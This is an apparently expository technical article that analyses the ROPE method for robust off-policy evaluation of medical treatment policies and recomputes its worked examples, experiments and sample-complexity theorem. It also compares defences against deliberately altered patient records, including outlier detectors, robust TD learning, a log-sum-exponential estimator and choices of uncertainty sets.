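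If only the age mix can change and δ is 0.8, old patients can make up at most $0.5/0.8=62.5\%$ of the future population. The policy's worst-case value is then $0.625\times0.5+0.375\times0.9=0.65$. At δ = 0.4 the cap exceeds 100%, so everyone could be old and the worst-case value is 0.50.

If everything about the population may change, the worst-case population can contain a larger share of the patients who did not recover, whatever their age. They are 30% of the original population, but can make up $0.3/0.8=37.5\%$ of the new one at δ = 0.8 and 75% at δ = 0.4.

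| δ | No shift | Only age may shift | Everything may shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The value of 0.25 is below the recovery rate of either age group, so no change in the age mix could produce it. The formula printed in the paper would give 0.75 for age at δ = 0.8, which is higher than the average with no shift.

Singh and colleagues use a similar half-young, half-old population to explain δ. They describe a δ of 0.8 as suitable if the share of old patients could fall to 40%. The cap is slightly looser and allows any share of old patients between 37.5% and 62.5%.

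The worst-case estimate holds only for the shifts the expert named. If the age mix stayed the same but recovery among old patients fell from 50% to 35%, the average would be 0.625, below the calculated worst case of 0.65.

Few patients share the same exact age or laboratory value, so averaging outcomes at each value is harder than averaging them within two age groups. For continuous features, ROPE uses a bound by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong that pools patients with similar $Z$. The bound assumes that a constant $L$ limits how fast the expected outcome changes with $Z$. This constant can affect the bound as much as δ does. If $L$ is zero, the bound equals the plain average whatever δ is. If $L$ is very large, the bound does not pool patients and uses each patient's own weighted outcome instead of a group average. The experiments set $L$ to 1 for synthetic data and 0.01 for warfarin, and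 the paper does not explain either choice.

### The method for a sequence of decisions

In a Markov decision process, the shift affects how patients move from one state to the next. The expert splits the state into two parts, $s=(s^1,s^2)$, and names $s^1$ as the part whose behavior may change. For example, $s^1$ could be a patient's glucose level and $s^2$ the other vital signs. The probability of the next $s^1$ may shift within the same cap of $1/\delta$. The reward and the probability of the next $s^2$ given the next $s^1$ stay fixed.

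The worst-case value then satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{\nu\in U(s,a)}\sum_{s'^1}\nu(s'^1)\sum_{s'^2}P_0(s'^2|s,a,s'^1)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $P_0$ is the original transition model, $s'=(s'^1,s'^2)$ is the next state, and $U(s,a)$ contains every distribution ν for $s'^1$ that obeys the cap. ROPE estimates $P_0$ by counting transitions in the records and $r$ by averaging rewards. It starts with $V=0$ everywhere and updates every state in turn. Each update averages $V$ over $s'^2$ and then takes the worst δ share over $s'^1$, as in the single-decision case. In the experiments, ROPE stopped once a full pass changed every state's value by less than 0.01.

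This procedure works because it assumes *SA-rectangularity*, meaning that the shift at each state-action pair is independent of the shifts at all the others. In the worst case, glucose can therefore rise after one treatment and fall after another, depending on which is more harmful in each state. But a real change, such as a new diet on the ward, would probably affect many states similarly.

The assumption also makes a given δ much more severe than in the single-decision case, because the caps multiply across steps. At δ = 0.8, a 20-step history can become up to $1.25^{20}\approx87$ times as likely as in the original environment. An analyst who chose 0.8 by thinking about the makeup of the whole population, as in the age example, would get a far more pessimistic answer than intended.

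### Experiments with a single decision

No experts took part in the experiments; Singh and colleagues named the features themselves. In both single-decision experiments they then shifted those same features, so the results show how ROPE performs when the expert's list is exactly right. They mainly compare ROPE with JointDRO, which takes the worst case over shifts in all variables together. They also compare it with "Standard", which makes no correction, and inverse probability weighting (IPW), which corrects only for the change of policy.

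The synthetic experiment has two patient features, a yes-or-no treatment and a numerical outcome. The researchers drew 2,000 patients from the original population and estimated the value of a policy that treats somewhat more often. They then shifted the first feature by increasing amounts and computed the true value from 20,000 new patients. With δ = 0.8, Standard had the lowest mean squared error for small shifts, ROPE for moderate shifts and JointDRO for large shifts. A large shift takes the population outside ROPE's uncertainty set, where JointDRO's extra pessimism happens to help.

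Squared error is an odd way to judge a worst-case estimate because it penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A good worst-case estimate lies below the true value by as little as possible. ROPE's success at moderate shifts also partly reflects how well δ = 0.8 matched the shifts the researchers chose.

The warfarin experiment used records of 5,528 real patients. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose varies widely between patients. The reward was 1 for a correct dosing decision and 0 otherwise. The data include each patient's best dose, so the researchers could check any policy. They fitted a dosing policy by linear regression, then removed growing numbers of patients with a recorded race from the test data. The policy did worse for patients whose race was unknown, so its true value fell as they removed more of the others. ROPE had a lower mean squared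 error than IPW. The errors of Standard (about 0.1) and JointDRO (about 0.7) were too large to show on the plot.

JointDRO's mean squared error of 0.7 is suspiciously high. It corresponds to a typical error of about 0.84 on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. At δ = 0.8, letting everything shift can lower an accuracy by at most 0.2, and IPW, which ignores the change in population, had a much smaller error. Most of JointDRO's error therefore probably had another source, such as variation in the importance weights or the approximate solver. The experiment is better evidence that ROPE improves on IPW than that it improves on a well-implemented JointDRO.

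### Experiments with a sequence of decisions

In the cliff-walking experiment, a simulated walker crosses a six-by-six grid, losing 1 point per step and 100 for falling off a cliff along one edge. It moves at random and sometimes slips towards the cliff. The researchers added a second state feature that was pure noise. ROPE let only the walker's position shift, while JointDRO also let the noise shift.

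The sepsis experiment used a simulator with 1,440 states, built from four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes. The reward is +1 if the patient leaves intensive care alive and −1 if the patient dies. ROPE let only the glucose dynamics shift. Each number below is the mean of ten runs.

| Experiment | δ | Standard | JointDRO | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | 0.8 | −1,136 | −1,222 | −1,191 |
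| Cliff walking | 0.4 | −1,136 | −1,448 | −1,416 |
| Sepsis | 0.8 | −0.037 | −0.939 | −0.662 |

ROPE was less pessimistic than JointDRO every time. At the same δ, JointDRO allows every shift that ROPE allows, so ROPE's worst case can never be lower, and only the size of the difference is informative. In cliff walking at δ = 0.4, ROPE's reduction in value was only about a tenth smaller than JointDRO's. In the sepsis experiment it was almost a third smaller, although ROPE's results varied much more between runs (a standard deviation of 0.148, against 0.006 for JointDRO).

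Neither experiment measured the accuracy of its estimates, because the researchers did not report the policy's true value in any changed environment. The ROPE estimate of −0.662 for sepsis may be too pessimistic to be useful. If every stay ended in discharge or death and later rewards counted in full, it would mean that 83% of patients died, compared with 52% under the standard estimate. The paper also mentions a change in the share of diabetics as a reason for the test, but that would change the mix of patients on arrival, which the robust Bellman equation does not cover.

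The sepsis data also came from the policy under evaluation. The researchers trained this policy on 1,000 simulated histories, then used it to generate the 10,000 histories for the evaluation, so all importance weights were 1. Bennett and colleagues point out that finding the worst case is still a real problem with such data, because nobody has observed the worst-case environment. But the experiment did not test the off-policy part of the method, which causes most of the trouble with hospital records.

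The paper's text reports that the sepsis value fell "by 21 times" under JointDRO and 14 times under ROPE, but the ratios in its table are about 25 and 18. Using medians does not remove the discrepancy. Ratios to a number so close to zero mean little, so the drops of 0.90 and 0.63, on a scale from −1 to 1, are easier to interpret.

### Does the estimate improve with more data?

Theorem 1 in the paper bounds the error that comes from estimating the transition model. It assumes at least $n$ samples from every state-action pair and rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the error in the robust value is at most of order

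$$\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}|S|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac1n\log\frac{4|S|^2|A|}{\beta}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The error would thus shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, as it does without a worst case.

The theorem covers only uncertainty sets that limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_z Q(z)\log\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}$, to a radius κ (the paper reuses δ for this). It does not apply to the sets in the experiments, which cap the density ratio instead. Singh and colleagues say the proof needs Pinsker's inequality, which turns a limit on KL divergence into a limit on the total difference between two distributions, and they knew of no such inequality for the density-ratio cap.

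The proof in the appendix does not establish the theorem. It compares the true transition probabilities with every distribution in the uncertainty set around the estimated ones. The difference has two parts: the sampling error $\epsilon_P$, and the distance from the center of the set to its edge, which Pinsker's inequality limits to $\sqrt{2\kappa}$. With $\epsilon_r$ for the error in the estimated rewards, the proof arrives at

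$$\text{error}\le\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}\,(\epsilon_P+\sqrt{2\kappa})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

More data reduces $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_P$ but not $\sqrt{2\kappa}$, which the stated theorem leaves out. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this term contributes about $40\,r_{\max}$, although no value can exceed $10\,r_{\max}$.

Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that an argument of this kind leaves a term of order $\sqrt{2\kappa}$, and use it only for radii close to zero. For other radii they work with the dual form of the worst case, an equivalent problem that is easier to analyze, and obtain an error of order

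$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{|S|}}{\kappa\,p\,(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt n}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $p$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The $1/\sqrt n$ rate is therefore correct for a fixed environment, but Theorem 1 has no $p$ in it, and for KL sets $p$ matters.

Suppose a treatment causes death with probability $p = 1/10{,}000$. Within a KL radius of 0.1, that probability could rise to about 2.3% in the worst case. An analyst with $n = 1{,}000$ samples has a 90% chance of seeing no such death, and would then estimate even the worst-case probability as zero. If $p$ shrinks as $n$ grows, so that it is always $1/(10n)$, the error falls only about as fast as $1/\log n$, so the bound in Theorem 1 cannot hold for every environment.

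Later results also depend on $p$. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a $1/\sqrt n$ bound that holds for every policy at once, but only when $n$ is at least $32/p$ times a logarithmic factor. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows that, over a wide range of radii, the number of samples any method needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy grows as $1/p$ in the hardest cases. Once the radius κ reaches $\log(1/p)$, the worst case puts all the probability on the worst next state.

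The cap that ROPE uses in its experiments is easier to handle. At δ = 0.8, it lets the probability of the rare death rise only from 0.01% to 0.0125%. The CVaR formula also bounds the error directly. An error of $\epsilon_P$ in the transition probabilities changes the expectation in the formula by at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon_P$ times the range of $V$, and the formula then divides by δ. The total error is therefore of order $\epsilon_P/\delta$. This bound does not involve $p$ or a leftover term, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

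Other researchers have studied closely related sets in more detail. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed when the worst share applies at every step. Bennett and colleagues bound the density ratio from below as well as above. Their estimator's error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ even when the models it relies on converge more slowly, and it comes with confidence intervals for the worst-case value. Both studies let the whole next state shift, as JointDRO does, rather than only the features an expert has named.

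## How to guard against altered records and choose which shifts to plan for

An analyst who suspects altered records can look for them before estimating anything. Lobo and colleagues tested whether two standard outlier detectors could find the records that DOPE had changed, with α at 5% and ε at 0.5σ. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags points that take only a few splits to isolate. Local Outlier Factor flags points whose surroundings are much sparser than their neighbors'. The table converts the reported rates into flags per 1,000 records, of which 50 are altered and 950 are clean.

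| Detector | Estimator attacked | Cancer: altered / clean | HIV: altered / clean | Gridworld: altered / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | WDR | 50 / 247 | 24 / 152 | 50 / 855 |
| Isolation Forest | PDIS | 50 / 295 | 9 / 162 | 50 / 475 |
| Local Outlier Factor | WDR | 1 / 48 | 4 / 67 | 1 / 67 |
| Local Outlier Factor | PDIS | 0 / 48 | 16 / 67 | 2 / 57 |

Lobo and colleagues conclude that the altered records are hard to distinguish from the originals, but the reason differs between domains. In Cancer, Isolation Forest found every altered record, but five out of six records it flagged were clean. In HIV, it missed about half of the altered records in the attack on WDR and did no better than flagging at random in the attack on PDIS. Local Outlier Factor missed nearly all the altered records in Cancer and Gridworld, possibly because the attack moved many records in the same direction,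 so that they became each other's neighbors.

The paper gives only one pair of rates per test. A stricter threshold might have removed many of the false alarms in Cancer, and the Gridworld detector, which flagged 90% of clean records, probably had a badly chosen threshold. On the other hand, the attacker did not try to evade either detector beyond keeping each change within ε.

### What happens if the analyst discards the flagged records

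Each of the 500 simulated cancer patients has 30 recorded time steps. If a detector flagged 26% of clean steps independently, only about one patient in 8,400 would keep a complete history. Importance sampling needs the complete sequence of actions, but BRM could still use the remaining steps because it fits each transition separately. In practice, flags would probably cluster in the sickest patients, so more histories would stay complete, but they would come from healthier patients.

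A discarded record may also be the one that matters most to the estimate. If a detector flags the only treated patient in the earlier five-patient example, dropping that record lowers the normalized estimate from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves a direct method with no data on treatment.

Finding and removing every altered record may not be enough. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, added noise to the states in simulated robot data and then removed exactly the noisy records. Policies learned from the remaining data still performed worse than those learned from clean data, especially when the dataset was small. The researchers attribute this to the gaps that removal left in the sequences.

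Liu and colleagues instead repair the records with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The first model examines short windows of consecutive steps and estimates how much noise each step contains. A second model, trained on the steps that appear clean, rewrites the others. Policies learned from the repaired records performed close to those learned from clean data, but the study did not measure how accurately a given policy could be evaluated from those records. In hospital data, the repair could also replace a reading that shows a real, sudden deterioration with a more typical one.

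A doctor can judge such cases better but can't review thousands of them. At the rates for the attack on WDR, Isolation Forest would flag about 8,800 of the 50,000 steps in the HIV data. Reviewing the most influential records first, as Gottesman and colleagues did with the blood-pressure readings, takes far less work, although influence scores can miss important records too.

### Estimators that limit the effect of bad data

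Another option is to keep every record and use an estimator that a few bad records cannot change much. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates a policy's value by repeatedly adjusting its estimate for each state towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* considers an adversary who can replace each reward with probability α. The adversary can make ordinary TD learning converge to any answer, however small α is, because false rewards can be arbitrarily large.

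The paper's method, Robust-TD, replaces the average of past rewards, weighted by state features, with a median of means. Suppose 14 rewards are 1 and a false one is 1,000. Their average is 67.6. If the analyst splits them into five groups of three, the group averages are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 334, and the median is 1. Robust-TD also spaces out the rewards it uses, since consecutive ones are correlated, and resets implausibly large estimates to zero. Its expected squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, down to a floor of order α that does not depend on the size of the false rewards. The paper proves that no method can avoid such a floor in general.

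Robust-TD evaluates a given policy, but it assumes that the recorded states are correct and that the data came from that same policy. The second assumption matters because an extreme value in off-policy data may be genuine and important. In the five-patient example, the weighted outcomes are 4, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.9, but their median is 0.25 because the median does not reflect the size of the 4, which is the only evidence about treatment.

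The estimator in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* does use importance weights. It applies to single decisions, both for evaluating a given policy and for learning a new one. With $w_i$ for patient $i$'s weight and $r_i$ for the reward, which must not be negative, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{LSE}}=\frac1\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\lambda w_i r_i}\Big),\qquad\lambda<0$$

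A very large weighted reward adds almost nothing to the sum. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches the plain importance-sampling estimate. The table applies the formula to the five patients before and after an alteration raises the treated patient's weight from 4 to 80.

| Estimate | Weight of 4 | Weight of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | 0.90 | 16.10 |
| Log-sum-exponential, λ = −0.1 | 0.79 | 2.35 |
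| Log-sum-exponential, λ = −1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

At λ = −1 the alteration has almost no effect, but only because the estimate leaves out most of the treated patient's contribution even in clean data. The formula shrinks only large values, so it does not protect against an attacker who wants to lower the estimate.

The paper bounds the estimator's bias and variance for evaluation. Its main guarantee for noisy rewards is about learning and bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best available one. The paper also considers errors in the estimated behavior policy, which are one way DOPE's altered state features affect an estimate. But DOPE optimizes those errors to do the most damage, and it also changes the states at which the analyst looks up the evaluation policy's probabilities.

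A hospital can prevent altered features from changing the denominator of an importance weight by having a computer assign treatments with known probabilities and store each probability securely with the record. The altered features can still change the numerator, so the estimate remains open to attack.

Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, let an adversary change everything, including the states, in a fraction of the patient histories. Their method learns a new policy instead of evaluating a given one. It repeatedly fits a cautious value function, using regression methods that tolerate corrupted data, and then improves the policy. The setting has more features than histories, and only $s$ of the features matter.

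With enough data, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most order $H^3\sqrt{C s\alpha}$, where $H$ is the number of decisions, α is the share of altered histories and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. This version of the method uses a regression that is impractical to compute. A faster regression changes the dependence on α to $\alpha^{1/4}$, though another step remains hard to compute.

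The bound is of little use at the corruption levels in the DOPE experiments. Over 13 decisions, the average length of the sepsis stays, with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 13. But if $C$, $s$ and the hidden constant are all 1, altering 5% of histories gives a bound of about 490. DOPE also spreads its changes across patients. If it altered 5% of steps at random in the HIV data, about 92% of the 50-step histories would contain at least one altered step. None of these guarantees covers the case DOPE creates, in which an analyst evaluates one policy from another policy's records after someone has altered the patients' features.

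### Choosing which features may shift, and how far

Once the records seem sound, the analyst has to decide which future populations to plan for. Singh and colleagues suggest choosing δ from summary statistics for the hospitals that will use the policy, such as the distributions of age, sex and other illnesses. If $P$ is the recorded population and $Q$ the expected one, the largest δ that covers $Q$ is

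$$\delta=\min_z\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

δ limits how much a group's share can grow. In their half-old population, if the old share fell to 40%, the young share would rise from 50% to 60%, so δ = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 is enough. They arrived at 0.8 by mistakenly treating δ as setting a minimum share for each group (0.8 × 50% = 40%).

Small groups can make this rule very pessimistic. If patients with a rare complication go from 1% to 3% of the population, δ has to be 1/3. The same δ lets any other group's share triple too, so a population in which half the patients are old could become entirely old. A separate limit for the rare group may be better.

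Statistics for one feature at a time may also not be enough. Suppose half the recorded patients are old, 20% have diabetes and the two are unrelated, so 10% are old and diabetic. A new hospital reports that 60% of its patients are old and 30% have diabetes. If the two are unrelated there as well, 18% of its patients are old and diabetic, which requires δ ≈ 0.56. If all its diabetics are old, 30% are both, and δ has to be 0.33. The analyst needs the number of patients who are both old and diabetic to know which δ to use.

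Omitting a feature that shifts can make the worst-case value too high. Return to the example where 90% of young patients and 50% of old patients recover, and add diabetes, which affects half of each age group:

| Patients | Recovery without diabetes | Recovery with diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 95% | 85% |
| Old | 65% | 35% |

An expert who lists only age gets a worst-case value of 0.65 at δ = 0.8, as before. Suppose a hospital adopts the policy, and 62.5% of its patients are old, which the expert allowed for, but 80% of each age group has diabetes. The policy's true value there is 0.58. Adding diabetes to the list without changing δ lowers the worst case only to 0.64, still above the true value. Old diabetics have doubled from 25% to 50% of patients, so δ must be lowered to 0.5 to cover this hospital, which gives a worst case of 0.50.

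An analyst can find features that an expert may have missed by testing which features differed between hospitals in the past, as Singh and colleagues did with intensive-care data. This requires patient-level data from each hospital.

For a sequence of decisions, δ limits changes in how patients move between states, so comparing transition rates between hospitals would be more relevant to choosing it than population statistics, which are little help. If an analyst wants no 20-step history to become more than 1.25 times as likely, δ has to be about 0.989 at each step, much closer to 1 than the 0.8 used in the sepsis experiment.

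Singh and colleagues call the choice of robustness level an open problem. When nobody can defend one value of δ, the analyst can calculate the value at which the decision would change. If a hospital requires a 60% recovery rate, the policy in the age example fails once old patients exceed 75% of the population, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.67. Doctors can then judge whether such a population is plausible. If the policy must instead outperform current care, the analyst should calculate the worst-case difference between the two, because current care might also do worse with older patients.

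### Other kinds of uncertainty set

ROPE's experiments limit how much any group's share can increase. Nian Si and colleagues, and the later *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022), instead limit the KL divergence for patients and outcomes together. A doubly robust estimator can reduce errors in calculating the worst case, but it does not make the set of allowed shifts more realistic.

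The age example shows how pessimistic a joint KL set can be. Raising the share of old patients from 50% to 62.5% produces a KL divergence of about 0.032 and a recovery rate of 0.65. A KL set just large enough to include that shift also includes populations where recovery falls to 0.58, because those populations can have more patients who did not recover, whatever their age.

A compromise is to limit shifts in patients and in outcomes separately. Suppose the age mix may shift with δ = 0.8, and outcomes within each age group may shift with δ = 0.9. Worst-case recovery falls to about 89% for the young and 44% for the old, and the overall value is 0.61. A single limit on joint shifts would need δ = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to cover all these cases, which gives a value of 0.58. Separate limits would suit a hospital that expects older patients and slightly less effective treatment, but they require justifying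 two values of δ.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, instead address uncertainty about outcomes for patients and treatments that are rare in the records. They assume that the analyst knows the future distribution of patients and that outcomes for the same patient and treatment stay the same. Their method looks for predictions that do well against the worst outcome model that approximately matches certain averages in the data. The predictions follow the records where there are plenty of them, but where the records are sparse compared with the future population, the predictions move towards a default that the analyst chose in advance.

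The method beat the comparison methods in 72% of tests where both the patients and the policy changed, and in more than 90% where only the policy changed. Its estimate is not a guaranteed minimum, because if the default is optimistic, predictions for rarely seen patients will be optimistic too. The method suits a hospital that knows its future patients, while ROPE suits one that knows only which features may change.

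### Why a worst-case value does not correct altered records

ROPE builds its uncertainty set around the recorded population and calculates each group's outcomes from the records, so if someone has altered the records, both are wrong. Suppose the five patients in the earlier example are all the same age and only age may shift. With only one age group, the worst-case value equals the plain estimate, so the alteration that raises the plain estimate from 0.9 to 16.1 also raises ROPE's answer to 16.1.

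An attacker can mislead ROPE without changing the ordinary estimate. Suppose 100 patients all have a weight of 1, and 45 of 50 young patients and 25 of 50 old patients recover. The attacker changes the records of five old patients who did not recover to make them appear young. The overall recovery rate is still 70%, but old patients now seem less common and more likely to recover (25 of 45 instead of 25 of 50). At δ = 0.8, the worst-case value rises from 65% to 67%, although a real population with 62.5% old patients would still have a recovery rate of 65%.

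Allowing every variable to shift would protect against altered records in a limited case. If an attacker has altered a share α of the records, a joint uncertainty set with δ = 1 − α includes the distribution of the unaltered records. For a single decision, the worst-case value over this set is then no higher than the average weighted outcome in the unaltered records, provided the attacker cannot influence the weights. When the analyst fits the behavior policy to data that include the altered records, as in the DOPE experiments, the weights of the unaltered records change too.

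Singh and colleagues warn about adversaries who manipulate the environment where the hospital will use the policy, not the past records. To check for both problems, an analyst can alter a few records within DOPE's limits, recompute the worst-case value and see how much it changes.
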